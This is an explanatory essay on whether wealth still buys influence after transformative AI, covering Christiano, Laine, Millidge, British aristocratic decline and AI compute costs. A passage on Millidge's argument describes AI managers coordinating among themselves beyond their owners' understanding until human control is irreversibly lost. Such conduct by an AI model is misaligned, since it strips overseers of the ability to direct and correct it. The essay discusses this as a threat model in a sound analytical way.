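# Whether money can still shape the world after transformative AI

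## What the question is and where it came from

Economists, philosophers and people who build AI disagree about what money will be able to do once machines can do most intellectual work. Today a rich person who wants to change something mostly has to pay other people to work on it. If AI systems did that work, money might become the main way to influence events, or it might become close to useless, and serious writers hold both views. Crouse reported in *How OpenAI's Corporate Structure Works and Why Changing It Matters* (2025) that the operating agreement of the for-profit arm of OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, advised viewing any investment "in the spirit of a donation", because it might be hard to tell what money would be for once artificial general intelligence (AGI) had arrived.

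In the same notice, OpenAI warned investors that they could lose their investment, that the company might never make a profit, and that it could reinvest all its cash flow in research without owing them anything. Its mission came ahead of profit. When it set up its for-profit arm, OpenAI (2019) also capped the first investors' returns at 100 times their stake and assigned anything above that to the controlling nonprofit.

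OpenAI has since dropped the cap. Under the structure it announced in October 2025, described in OpenAI's *Our structure*, all shareholders own ordinary stock that rises in proportion to the company's value. Four months later, OpenAI announced $110 billion of new investment in *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026), at a valuation of $730 billion before the new money. Companies such as Amazon and NVIDIA are investing tens of billions of dollars, so they presumably expect a stake in an AI company to be worth something. This is weak evidence about the world after AGI, because a stake can pay off well before AGI arrives.

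### The terms

Labour means human mental or physical effort that produces something of value. Capital is everything else that is productive, including factories, data centres and software, and the financial claims on them, such as shares. Money means only funds that someone can spend. A data centre is capital but not money, so its owner may be rich but short of cash.

AGI is AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people, though other definitions are in use. OpenAI's charter, which the programmer Simon Willison quotes, defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", which on its face includes physical work too. Crouse writes that OpenAI and Microsoft may have settled on a much more down-to-earth definition in their contract, a product that generates $100 billion in profits. The economist Tyler Cowen doubts that the concept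 is well defined at all. In *Human Life in a Post-AGI World*, a talk at Google DeepMind, Cowen (2026) argued that strong AI is a continuum with no single point of arrival. He is probably right, but the dispute about money depends much more on how much work still needs a person than on when AGI arrives.

Transformative AI is AI that changes the economy and society at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Because this definition depends on the AI's effects, an AGI that a government kept locked in a laboratory might not qualify. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than any human or human organisation at almost everything. An AI is aligned if it reliably pursues what it is meant to pursue, so one always has to ask who decides what that is. In 2019 OpenAI wrote of systems "aligned with human values". Life would be very different under a superintelligence aligned with the aims of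 its owner or of one government, and the role of money would differ in each case.

By late 2026 AI was already doing a good deal of intellectual work. In September of that year Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, a proposal for tracking how far AI builds its own successors. Anthropic estimated that Claude led about 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports that Claude at least collaborated on more than 90% of the work and ran none of it with full autonomy. Anthropic sampled about 15,000 tasks from internal records and had Claude investigate how staff carried them out, and a separate Claude model then graded Claude's contribution. The exact figure is open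 to some doubt because Anthropic used its own product to grade that product's work, but the increase is large enough that it would remain even with a lot of grading error.

In an October 2026 interview with Cheeky Pint (2026), *Why Sam Altman is against a single superintelligence*, OpenAI's chief executive talked about the company's internal experiments in proving problems as hard as Navier–Stokes, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. They also discussed how extra computing power, used while the models work on a problem, makes huge swarms of AI agents possible. Computing power is for sale, so someone with enough money can now buy a kind of effort that used to depend on recruiting a few exceptional people.

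### Four questions inside one

People who say that money won't matter after AGI may mean that money and prices will disappear, that money will no longer buy results, that the people who hold it today will have lost it, or that saving it now is a bad plan. Someone can accept one of these claims and reject the rest, and a fair amount of the disagreement comes from people arguing about different claims.

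If one AI-run company has spare electricity and another has spare computing time, they need a rate at which to swap the two, and that rate is a price even if no human ever sees it. Prices would become unnecessary only if a single planner, perhaps one AI system, allotted everything directly. So an economy after AGI could have many prices and still leave no role for humans with savings.

Whether money buys results is a separate question. Today, a charity with $10 million that wants a vaccine for a neglected disease has to find specialists, judge which are good, and persuade them to leave their current work. With AGI, it could rent a thousand copies of an AI virologist, and the same $10 million would go much further. But if a superintelligence aligned with the welfare of all humanity had already developed the vaccine and was giving it away, the charity would find nothing useful to buy, even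 though prices would still exist and it would still have its $10 million.

Money might also keep all its power but end up in different hands. Suppose two people each have $100,000, one in government bonds and the other in shares of a power company that supplies data centres. If inflation wipes out the bonds' value during the transition while the shares multiply in value, the bondholder has nothing and the shareholder can buy more than before. If a government then seizes the power company, the shareholder has nothing either, though money may still work well for the government.

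Saving can be a mistake even for someone who loses none of the money. Suppose a donor invests $1 million and finds after the transition that it has grown a hundredfold. If she wanted to prevent an AI catastrophe, the research she could have funded was needed earlier. If she wanted a comfortable old age, general abundance may have provided one anyway. Saving is the right plan only if money still exists, she still owns hers, it buys something she wants, and it does more good later than it would have done now. Two people could therefore agree completely about the economy after AGI and still disagree about what to do with this year's salary.

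### Absolute and relative wealth

Much of the remaining disagreement depends on what it means to be rich. A person's absolute wealth is what they can buy, and their relative wealth is their share of all resources.

A person's purchasing power and her share of the world's wealth can move in opposite directions. Suppose someone has $1 million in a world whose total wealth is $500 trillion, so she owns two billionths of the whole. If total wealth grows a thousandfold in real terms after AGI and her investments grow only tenfold, she can buy ten times as much as before, but her share falls to a hundredth of what it was. To keep the same share, she would need $1 billion.

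Whether she should care about her absolute wealth or her share depends on what she wants. Food, medicine and a pleasant house depend on absolute wealth, so someone who mainly wants those can watch her share collapse without much regret. Scott Alexander has this sort of person in mind in his Astral Codex Ten post *You Have Only X Years To Escape Permanent Moon Ownership*. He caricatures her as someone who spends the decisive years of history on business software and ends up with "a moon 20% bigger" than everybody else's. This seems fair as mockery of a desire for comfort, or for status among moon-owners.

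This argument has less force against people with scope-sensitive goals, for which twice the resources are worth roughly twice as much, however much one already has. One person might want as many happy lives as possible to exist, and another might want as much of the universe as possible left untouched. Both want to decide how distant galaxies are used. Only a finite number of galaxies are within reach, so the two compete for shares of a fixed supply. Much of politics works the same way, since doubling a campaign budget gains little if the opponent's budget doubles too.

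### From Christiano's essay to the "permanent underclass"

An early and careful statement in the modern debate is *Machine intelligence and capital accumulation*, which the AI researcher Paul Christiano posted on his blog, Rational Altruist, on 14 May 2014. He began by noting that who was rich a thousand years ago seems to have had little predictable effect on today's world, and he thought there was a good chance that AI would end this pattern.

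To explain why, Christiano set out a model that he called naive. Resources in one period produce the resources of the next, and the values that control the old resources also control the new ones. A set of values, such as utilitarianism or one person's self-interest, controls a resource if the resource serves those values. If everyone reinvests everything, total resources grow and the shares stay the same, but people who consume part of what they have lose share to those who reinvest it all. In a hypothetical case, a group that starts with 1% of all resources and reinvests everything, while everyone else reinvests 90% and earns the same return, will hold half of all resources after about 44 periods. Eventually the most patient values control nearly everything, and the distribution stops changing.

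The real world has not behaved like this. Christiano attributed most of the gap to the fact that the most important resources are people, and nobody who controls the world today can control the people of tomorrow. Children do not reliably inherit their parents' values. The owner of 1% of the world's capital collects only about 0.3% of world output, because most output goes to wages, and governments tax or confiscate much of that 0.3%. Owners also die and leave their fortunes to managers or heirs who want slightly different things.

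Machine intelligence could weaken each of these obstacles, though some of Christiano's reasons are better than others. His point about wages is nearly arithmetic. If machines do all the labour, someone who owns 1% of the machines collects 1% of what labour used to earn. Loyal succession is plausible too, since an owner might build a machine manager with exactly the owner's values and keep copies of it running indefinitely. But this assumes that people learn to align AI with its owner's aims, as does the hope of passing values from one generation of machines to the next, and Christiano wrote only that they "probably, eventually" would. His answer on taxation is the weakest. He supposed that machines might win political representation, in which case an owner whose values were shared by 1% of the machines would have no special reason to fear redistribution. But if only humans could vote, the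 state could go on taxing capital as heavily as it liked.

Christiano also considered whether luck could change people's shares of wealth, since fortunes shrink through accidents and windfalls to strangers. He argued that losses nobody recovers only slow growth for everyone. He added that if strangers do collect the windfalls, being well placed to collect them is itself an asset, and someone who owns 1% of everything could own 1% of that asset too.

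Christiano concluded that the arrival of machine intelligence might bring a "crystallization of influence", an idea he found "plausible though very far from certain". He also warned that influence may shift a great deal before its distribution becomes fixed, perhaps largely to machines with values alien to ours. Fixing the distribution would benefit only those who still held some influence at that point, and nothing in his model shows that today's owners will. That August he followed up with *Three impacts of machine intelligence* (2014), which covers much faster growth, very low human wages, and a future shaped partly by non-human values.

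Ten years later, other writers took up the two halves of his conclusion separately. The AI researcher Beren Millidge stressed the movement of influence in *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment*, posted on 12 May 2024, which compared human owners after AGI to the landed aristocracy when industry arrived. Rudolf Laine, who writes as L Rudolf L, stressed the freezing. In *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI*, posted on 28 December 2024, he argued that AI would make existing powers more effective and harder to dislodge. Many readers took the essay as a tip about personal savings, so he added a note explaining that by capital he had also meant factories and data centres, and that his main concern was that society would have less reason to care about humans. Alexander replied in Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*, where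 his summary of Laine distinguished the spectacular growth of the whole economy from what happens to each person's place in it.

On 29 December 2025 the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel brought the question to a wider public with *Capital in the 22nd Century* (Trammell and Patel, 2025). It argued that full automation, in which machines can do all useful work, including physical work, would probably make inequality grow without end.

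In 2026 the subject spread from essays into gossip, with people talking about having only so many years left to escape the "permanent underclass". They feared that anyone who had not become rich before AGI never would. Alexander names Laine's essay and Trammell and Patel's among the pieces that inspired this talk, and observes that it troubles well-off people in Silicon Valley far more than it troubles the poor. Economists had also taken up the question by then. In 2026 Patel interviewed Trammell and Alex Imas of the University of Chicago, who is also Director of AGI Economics at Google DeepMind, about whether owners of capital would take a growing share of all income and how governments might tax it.

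## The case that money becomes the main way to change the world

Laine made this case at length in a December 2024 essay. The argument depends on the large assumption that AI becomes so good or so cheap at nearly all paid tasks that human work has almost no market value. Laine argued that money would then buy results more easily than ever, while people with only their own effort to offer would lose most of their chances to change anything.

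### Why money is bad at buying talent

Anyone with enough money can buy a factory or a building full of computers, but Laine wrote that it is much harder to turn money into work that can compete with the best. This is partly because it takes talent to recognise talent. A billionaire who wants a better battery but knows no chemistry can't tell a brilliant chemist from a merely confident one, and so relies on prizes and famous papers. Few people have outstanding ability and even fewer also have the credentials to show it, so rich buyers all compete for the same few people. Many of them turn the money down. A mathematician may care more about elegance than salary, and someone with the conviction to found a company would probably make a poor employee.

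Investors' behaviour fits this. Venture capital funds and large companies regularly pay very high prices for stakes in firms of a few people, and they would have less reason to if they could easily hire an equally good team. But the prices reflect more than talent, since a company that buys a start-up may also want its patents or customers, or want to eliminate a competitor.

Laine also gave two examples from the history of flight. The Wright brothers, funded by their bicycle shop, flew before Samuel Langley, the head of the Smithsonian Institution, who had ample funds for his flying machine. A century later, Jeff Bezos founded the rocket company Blue Origin two years before Elon Musk founded SpaceX. Laine put Bezos's fortune in 2000 at $4.7 billion and wrote that Blue Origin had much better funding than SpaceX for most of its history. SpaceX still became the more successful company. Fortune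 (2026) reported in April that SpaceX flew its Falcon 9 rocket 165 times in 2025 and accounted for 85% of American orbital launches.

One reader called the claim about funding untrue, writing that SpaceX had never had less money than Blue Origin, though its money came with more obligations because it was from investors, development contracts and sales. The blog Live in the Future estimates that about $28 billion in capital has gone into Blue Origin, all from Bezos, and that SpaceX raised about $12 billion before it sold shares to the public. Sacra's *Founder-Funded Long-Term Industrial Model* also puts SpaceX at about $12 billion. Laine therefore seems to be right about capital raised, but these totals leave out what SpaceX earned from customers and don't show what either company had to spend in the years when SpaceX pulled ahead.

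SpaceX's drive also brought in some of its money. When NASA sought bids to supply the International Space Station, SpaceX bid and won, while Blue Origin did not bid, according to an account from the Civitas Institute. Calling SpaceX poor is an exaggeration. But Bezos spent decades selling Amazon shares to pay for Blue Origin, as Fortune (2026) reported in July, and the money did not buy him a comparable record. Laine's argument depends on that part of the example.

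Two famous upsets can't show how often the richer side loses, because people rarely retell the races it won as expected. A later version of the essay, in the series The Intelligence Curse, leaves out both examples but keeps the point about investors.

### What changes when the workers are software

Laine expected people with money to find talent more easily, mainly because an AI worker's owner can copy it. He conceded that AI talent may be hard to judge too, since even specialists struggle to test models well, but buyers have to recognise a good AI only once. When a human researcher makes a breakthrough, buyers offer enormous sums for one person, but when an AI makes one, anyone can hire as many copies of it as they can afford chips to run.

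Copies compete with one another, which pushes their price down. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, found that the cost of running a language model at a fixed level of performance has fallen 9-fold to 900-fold a year, depending on the level. At those rates, work that costs $900 now would cost between $1 and $100 a year from now.

An AI also has no calling of its own that would lead it to turn down work. Laine's genius AI mathematician will readily spend its time checking routine code if a customer wants that, within the limits of its safety training.

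But the developer sets those bounds and also decides which models to sell. In late 2026, no outside customer can buy access to the best AI researcher. Anthropic had three unreleased models, according to the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). The newest scored 186.3 on the company's own index of capabilities, while Fable 5.2, the strongest model it had released, scored 179.4. That 6.9-point gap is larger than the 4.7-point gap between the released models Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. Whoever holds a model can copy it to get abundant talent, but everyone else gets that talent on the holder's terms. If developers permanently kept their best systems to themselves, control of a laboratory would be worth more than cash.

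### The routes that need no fortune

People who started with neither money nor power have often changed the world through outstanding work. Laine reviewed the routes they took and expected AI to narrow every one.

AI has made it easier to found a company for now, because a small team can do more and enter fields it doesn't know. Laine thought this might last if AI remained a tool that needed human direction. He thought it at least as likely that investors would eventually skip the founder. A fund could pay for hundreds of start-ups run entirely by AI and keep the ones that succeeded, and a person with a good idea but no savings would have nothing the fund needed.

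He was bluntest about the hard sciences. He thought human achievement there would probably end within a few years, because AI improves fastest where there is a clear signal of success. In the later version, he says only that it may end. Mathematics, where a computer can check a proof line by line, has gone much as he predicted. The same change will probably come more slowly in biology, where researchers have to wait for cells to grow before learning whether an idea was right.

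Thinkers such as Friedrich Hayek gained most of their influence because other people adopted their view of the world. Laine contrasted them with Paul Samuelson, who dominated mathematical economics but, in Laine's view, mattered less. Developing a worldview takes moral judgement as well as being correct, so a more intelligent AI would not automatically do it better. But Laine suspected that ideologies have power partly because genius is rare, and that if AI wrote a great many of them, none would stand out. This is one of his more speculative claims. Readers already have far more books than they could ever read, and they still settle on a few authors, partly because they trust the person.

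Laine thought politics should suffer least, since most voters want a human in the job and politicians write the rules about who may hold it. AI could make campaigns cheaper, which would help outsiders, but if expensive AI is noticeably better than cheap AI, the rich would benefit instead. He added that a talented politician might do better inside a company, because winning the internal struggle for control is worth more once AI employees supply the technical knowledge.

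War has offered outsiders little since Napoleon, because a modern army needs a large industrial base. AI armies could make coups easier, because a commander would need fewer people to go along with an order, or harder, because software can enforce who may give which orders more strictly than custom does. Laine did not claim to know which effect would be stronger, and he allowed that cheap drones and new tactics might let some newcomer beat an established army. He did not regard either a coup or a newcomer's war as a good way to shake up a society. He wrote almost nothing about religion, except that rising within a church resembles politics and founding one resembles the work of an intellectual, and the later version leaves religion out.

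The list has gaps. One reader pointed out that audiences still watch people play chess, though computers play it better, so fame in sport or the arts may remain open to someone with no capital. Laine later admitted that he had left out offices. Judges and generals get their influence from the rules that define their posts, so they don't need to be rich or outperform a machine. If human work loses its value, money will matter more relative to talent, but not necessarily relative to office.

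### The argument Laine meant to make

About a year later, Laine discussed the misreading of his essay in a retrospective. He thought the points about saving and inequality were each good, but his own point was that people in general would be in a weaker position. There would be less reason to care about humans, as his earlier note had stressed, and societies would lose the ambitious outsiders who have kept them dynamic by challenging those at the top. He thought *AGI entrenches capital and reduces dynamism in society* might have been a better title. In the comments, he called his opening about money not mattering after AGI "probably a confusing and misleading move".

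He had never recommended hoarding. He ended the original essay by calling the present a great time to do something ambitious, and wrote that he would be sad if a reader took a job in quantitative finance because of it. So he can agree with critics who say an ordinary saver would gain little influence. It would weaken his argument more if people without capital kept a good deal of leverage.

### If everyone can buy the same AI

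Two billionaires fighting over a new law can each hire a million copies of the same AI lobbyist. If both do, neither gains an advantage, just as neither of two rival campaigns gains one when both double their budgets.

A simple contest model, of the kind economists use for lobbying and research races, shows how much of Laine's argument still holds despite this. Each competitor has an amount of money *m*, and each of its dollars attracts an amount *a* of useful talent. Its chance of winning is its *a* × *m* divided by the sum of *a* × *m* across all competitors. If AI multiplies everyone's *a* by a thousand, each competitor's chance of winning stays the same.

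AI might also make everyone's *a* the same, which would favour the rich. Suppose a rich firm has $100 million and an *a* of 1, and a poor one has $1 million and brilliant founders who give it an *a* of 200. The poor firm has a two in three chance of winning. If both then rely on the same AI, its chance falls to 1 in 101, because only its founders' talent had made up for the difference in money. So the objection holds for rivals of similar wealth, but not for rich and poor ones. It also doesn't apply to someone who wants a cure for a disease, who has no opponent trying to prevent it and so gets the full benefit of cheaper research.

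The model assumes that more money wins once talent is equal, but large companies today also lose to small ones for reasons other than talent. A reader pointed out to Laine that Google was behind OpenAI and Anthropic in AI, even though it had invented the transformer (the design behind today's language models), owned DeepMind, built its own chips and had more cash than it could use. Laine replied that big companies struggle to hire and promote the right people, a problem that AI workers would reduce. He also expected AI to cut the bureaucracy and poor communication that slow down large organisations. A start-up can now rely on its head start in engineering while it looks for customers, but he argued that a large company with cheap AI engineers could copy the product before the customers arrived. He acknowledged that there was "definitely a chance" of a flaw in this reasoning.

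Copying AI talent should make it rarer for small firms to beat big ones, but it will probably still happen. The blog A Smart Bear lists weaknesses of big firms that have little to do with the quality of their staff. Their customers have built habits around the existing product and do not want it to change, and a small rival can offer cheaply what the big firm depends on for its profit. A thousand brilliant AI engineers would not make the owner of a profitable product eager to undercut it.

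Anthropic's recent rise shows that a company with fewer resources can catch up with a larger rival, but also that success quickly attracts money. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic almost certainly had much less computing power than OpenAI in 2025. 机器之心 reports that in November 2026 Anthropic's Fable 5.2 scored three points higher than OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra on Anthropic's index, although Anthropic ran the test and gave its own models more favourable settings. By then, however, Anthropic was no longer short of money. Josh You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, put its spending on computing at nearly $10 billion for the third quarter of 2026, up from $433 million for the whole of 2023. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) concluded from Anthropic's case that a lack of finance was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to further growth.

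So a talented newcomer can still persuade investors to hand over billions, and needs to. *Big-name AI founders could hit a wall* (Axios, 2025) observed that when star researchers leave to start their own laboratories, even the smartest approach will not work without that much money. If Laine's assumption came true, the newcomer would lose its bargaining position, because investors could get the same talent from a data centre.

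### What money could buy in 2026

OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof is the most striking example so far of buying an intellectual result. Live Science (2026) reported in *Why would you ruin your career?* that about 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours. The computer-checked proof shows that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. If all the agents ran the whole time, they put in 880,000 hours, or about 440 years of full-time work for one person. No employer could have hired 10,000 able mathematicians for those four days at any salary.

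It is less clear whether OpenAI's money bought the idea as well as the effort. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says the company took up the method after hearing of unpublished work by him and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. OpenAI denies having seen that work. If Buckmaster is right, the agents did a great deal of skilled work on a plan that came from people. In November the same two mathematicians released a heavily AI-assisted proof for the case with no outside force, which Terence Tao (2026) described in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity...* Two people with the right idea and good AI could evidently still compete with a swarm of agents. But Alpöge works for one of the richest AI companies, so the proof hardly shows that people without much money can compete.

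A computer alone can check a proof, but most research needs more than that. Codreanu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 637 American and British scientists for *AI in Science: Early Insights*, a study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech. On average, the scientists said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and about 25% said it had shrunk. Codreanu and colleagues concluded that when the early stages of research get easier, the bottleneck moves to later stages such as testing.

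This counts against the idea that cheap thinking turns directly into results, but only partly against Laine. Many tests are slow because laboratories are short of equipment and technicians, and money buys both. If thinking becomes nearly free, owning the laboratory may even become the decisive advantage, and other kinds of capital may become less useful. Neither money nor more AI scientists can shorten other tests, such as a trial that has to show whether patients are alive after five years.

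The evidence hardest to reconcile with Laine's argument comes from AI development, where money should matter most. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed figures on how the company's models had improved and wrote that better algorithms had dominated the growth in capabilities. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the state of the art, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. Comparisons between OpenAI's models support this. GPT-4.5 was better than o3 after the first stage of training, but it scored 137 on Anthropic's index against o3's 149, because o3 gained more from the later stage, in which a model learns by trial and reward.

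Money would matter less if better methods beat bigger budgets, but Kaplan's figure is limited evidence that they do. It covers most models, which may not include the strongest, as Vladimir Nesov pointed out on the forum LessWrong in a reply to backslashN (2026), *backslashN's Shortform*. It also counts only what went into training each model, not the very expensive search for better algorithms. Kaplan himself called computing perhaps the most important resource for AI research, according to 机器之心, because experiments and practice data consume so much of it. In 2025 Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on training its models, out of total expenses of about $9.7 billion, according to Epoch AI's account of press reports.

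In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) models progress in AI research as proportional to research labour to the power 0.55 times research computing to the power 0.45. Under this formula, a company that rented ten times as many AI researchers but added no chips for their experiments would speed up about 3.5 times. With ten times as much of both, it would speed up ten times. Tadepalli was responding to the nonprofit evaluator METR, whose *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) attributed 80% of the past year's speed-up to AI itself. Once Tadepalli allowed for the extra computing that Anthropic had reason to add, AI's share fell below half. Outsiders can't easily tell which estimate is right, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. On either estimate, a buyer with enough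 money could pay for both the research labour and the computing.

Ideas and money are also hard to separate because many improvements help only very large training runs. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) gives an example with invented numbers, in which a design makes a small run 1.1 times as efficient and a run 100,000 times larger 4 times as efficient. A lab with little money could have the same idea and get almost nothing from it. Peter Gostev of Arena AI goes further and is quoted in Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) as saying that any new breakthrough in capability probably came from more computing. That is hard to reconcile with Kaplan's figures if Gostev means single training runs, but more plausible if he includes the experiments.

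A lead that someone buys this way does not last long. Epoch AI estimates that the computing needed to train a model of a given ability falls about sixfold each year. At that rate, a rival with a hundredth of the leader's computing power could match the leader's current model in a little over two and a half years. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) puts the fall at 16-fold to 60-fold a year for abilities that some model has already reached, which would shorten the wait to 13 to 20 months. One critic objected that a few wastefully trained models drive that result, so the slower rate may be the safer guide. The leader also keeps improving in the meantime. For an owner who wants lasting superiority, a head start of a year or two is a poor return on tens of billions of dollars, unless that is long enough to do something that latecomers cannot undo.

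## The case that wealth held today will not carry over as influence

Even if AGI makes money more powerful, as Laine expected, people who are rich now might not be the ones with power afterwards. To keep her influence, an owner would have to hold the kinds of assets that turn out to matter, get a stake in the new companies that produce most of the growth, and get the people running those companies to do what she wants. She could fail at any of these, and nobody yet knows which assets or companies will matter. Today's rich could therefore lose their influence even without a crash or a revolution.

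Millidge made this case in his May 2024 essay. Even assuming a slow, peaceful transition that begins with people owning all the capital, he expected AI systems to end up with most of the economic power, though many people would live better than they do now. He was comparing humanity with AI, but most of his reasons apply equally to a comparison of today's rich with whichever humans get rich next.

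### What happened to the landowners

Before the Industrial Revolution most capital was farmland, and in Millidge's account a small landowning class held nearly all of it and ran the government. Industry needed huge investments in canals, railways and factories, so the landowners seemed best placed to own it, but within a century or two they were at best a minor force. Millidge concluded that even owning everything just before AGI might not be enough to keep influence afterwards.

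Historians agree that British landowners were once very rich. Evans reports that in 1873 about 7,000 people out of 32 million owned more than 80% of the United Kingdom. The Duke of Sutherland, who died in 1833, had one and a half million acres and left a million pounds besides, according to the London Review of Books' *Golden Dolly*. Historians also broadly agree that the landowners later declined. The London Review of Books' *The Decline and Fall of the British Aristocracy*, a review of David Cannadine's history, puts their peak in 1870 and describes a slide in their wealth, power and status ever since.

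The timing fits Millidge's story less well, because by 1870 Britain had been industrialising for about a century. According to a Macmillan history textbook, individual landowners suffered little materially from the Industrial Revolution and dominated Parliament for most of the nineteenth century. Bond and Morton, in *A reconsideration of the economic decline of the British aristocracy 1858–2018*, studied what hereditary peers left at death and found that the decline began only after the First World War. Farmland had lost almost two thirds of its value in the decades around 1900, yet the peers' fortunes had kept growing, probably because many had already moved money out of land. When their wealth did shrink, so did that of other rich people. The richest 1% of Britons held about 70% of the country's wealth around 1900 and less than 20% in the early 1980s. Taxes and politics seem to explain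 this decline better than the rise of factory owners does.

These records can understate or overstate the decline in wealth. *Trajectories of Aristocratic Wealth, 1858–2018* (2022) found that newly titled businessmen were much richer than the old landed peers and that their wealth masked a decline between the wars, which makes the old families look more durable than they were. But *Hidden Wealth* (Cummins, 2019) estimated that English elites concealed 20% to 32% of their wealth between 1920 and 1992, so the later fall was probably less steep than it appears.

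*Trajectories of Aristocratic Wealth, 1858–2018* attributes much of the aristocracy's loss of political influence to new political parties and to limits on the power of the House of Lords. A duke could therefore keep his fortune but lose his say in how the country was run. This supports Millidge's conclusion better than the wealth figures do.

Some families have stayed richer than average for generations. In *Intergenerational Wealth Mobility in England, 1858-2012*, Clark and Cummins followed 21,618 people with rare surnames, which let them track families without a complete family tree. People with the richest surnames in 1858–87 left estates nearly 190 times the average, on a logarithmic measure that limits the effect of a few giant estates. Four generations later, people with those surnames still left 3.6 times the average. Clark and Cummins estimated that each generation keeps 70% to 75%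 of the previous generation's lead, measured in logarithms. At 72%, a family with 100 times the average wealth would have about 28 times the average in the next generation, then 11, 6 and 3.

Both sides can use these numbers. Wealth predicts the wealth of great-great-grandchildren better than most people would guess, but by then nearly all of the original advantage has gone. It is also unclear whether money itself kept these families ahead. The top rate of inheritance tax rose from about 4% for the first generation to an average of 69% for people who died in 1960–93, but this hardly changed how fast their lead shrank. Clark and Cummins inferred that families pass on an underlying social competence, of which wealth is only one sign. If they are right, these families stayed ahead partly because of their abilities and education, which AGI would make much less valuable.

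The record from Florence is even longer. Barone and Mocetti (2016), in *What's your (sur)name?*, matched taxpayers of 1427 with people who had the same surnames in 2011. Descendants of a family near the top of the old distribution earned about 5% more than descendants of one near the bottom, and were more than 10% wealthier. It is remarkable that any advantage lasted six centuries, but one this small gives a family little influence over the city's future.

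The economists Doepke and Zilibotti wrote in *Social Class and the Spirit of Capitalism* (2005) that standard theories cannot explain why landowners, with their superior wealth and education, did not benefit most from industrialization. In *Occupational Choice and the Spirit of Capitalism* (2008), they proposed that families living on rents developed a taste for leisure, while middle-class families, whose work rewarded skill and experience, developed patience and a work ethic. This explanation weakens the comparison with AGI, because an idle owner could leave the hard work to an AI. Aristocrats could delegate to stewards, but less reliably, because stewards had their own interests.

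### New kinds of capital

Millidge's first mechanism is that a new economy runs on new kinds of capital. A landowner in 1780 knew roughly what a field would yield, and a good field was not vastly better than an average one. A factory was riskier but could pay far more, and its owner could use the profits to build another. Few people knew how to run a factory, while many had land or money to offer, so industrialists could bargain for most of the gain.

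Suppose a landowner has £100,000 growing at 3% a year and an industrialist has £5,000 growing at 12%. The industrialist is richer after 36 years. The landowner has lost no money and may not notice being overtaken until it is too late to change course.

Millidge suggested that the important capital after AGI might be computing power, AI systems or "ownership of minds", along with things nobody can name yet. Owners of ordinary houses and shops would then resemble the landowner. But owners can sell one kind of capital and buy another, as the British peers seem to have done before farmland prices collapsed. A change in the form of capital therefore mainly hurts people who don't switch, or who switch to the wrong kind.

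### Growth that savers cannot buy

An owner who can't tell where growth will come from could try to own a little of everything. Many savers already do something like this through index funds, which hold shares in every company on a list, such as 500 large American companies. Millidge objected that these lists mostly contain established companies, while most of the growth in an economic revolution comes from new ones.

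Suppose a company is worth $10 million when it starts, $500 billion when it goes public, and $1 trillion a few years later. A founder who kept the whole company throughout would multiply her money 100,000 times. Someone who bought through an index fund on the first day of trading would double his. Venture capital funds buy in earlier, but most savers can invest in them only through a pension fund, if at all, with several middlemen taking fees. Nobody can buy a piece of every start-up. Some of the best ones need so little outside money that they hardly sell any shares, which is how many website and app founders kept large stakes.

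The leading AI companies are different so far, because they have to sell stakes to pay for their growth. OpenAI's backers include Amazon and NVIDIA, which are publicly traded, so an ordinary index investor already owns a tiny indirect stake in OpenAI. Millidge's objection would matter more if AI-run companies later grew from their own profits and had no reason to admit outside investors. If even a small part of each year's growth went to newcomers, the old owners' share would gradually shrink.

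### Owners who do not run the business

Even if an owner gets shares in the right company, she still has to make it do what she wants, and Millidge thought this was already hard. Managers work on the business all day and know its people and problems, while a shareholder with small stakes in hundreds of companies has little reason to study any of them. Managers also have most of the legal authority over daily decisions, so in practice shareholders can do little more than stop the worst abuses.

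AI managers would widen this gap. They could read everything the company produced, act faster than any board, and coordinate with other AI systems in industries that their owners barely understood. Millidge thought the loss of human control might become irreversible while people still legally owned nearly everything.

But a shareholder doesn't need to run a company to benefit from it. A retired teacher with shares in an oil company can't tell it where to drill, but she can spend her dividends on whatever she likes. She loses influence only if the managers stop paying her, or if what the company does matters more than anything she could do with the dividends. The second possibility deserves more attention for AI companies, because a decision about how to train or use a very capable system could easily matter more than the profit from it.

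A reader of Millidge's essay raised a more fundamental objection, close to Christiano's idea of a loyal machine manager. The reader thought people would probably keep most of the capital if they could build such managers and loyalty did not make the managers less competitive. The reader compared this to aristocrats entering the Industrial Revolution with 30% of the capital and 30% of all industrialists and workers devoted to making them richer. Millidge's third mechanism therefore depends heavily on how well alignment works, while the first two can hurt a particular owner even if alignment works perfectly.

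### What becomes scarce next

A reader of Laine's essay accepted that AI would replace labour but thought "capital" would then become a useless category. On this view, the important division today is between labour and everything else, because everyone has trouble finding good workers. Once good work is cheap, value should move to whatever still limits production, and the important divisions will be between kinds of capital.

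Suppose a company sells a service for $100 and spends $70 on engineers and $10 on electricity. If AI engineers cut the $70 to $1, the company makes a large profit at first, and so does every competitor. They all try to expand, which takes more electricity. If nobody can build power stations quickly, the companies bid against one another until much of the money they used to pay engineers goes to electricity. That money makes the owners of existing power stations rich, even though they have done nothing new.

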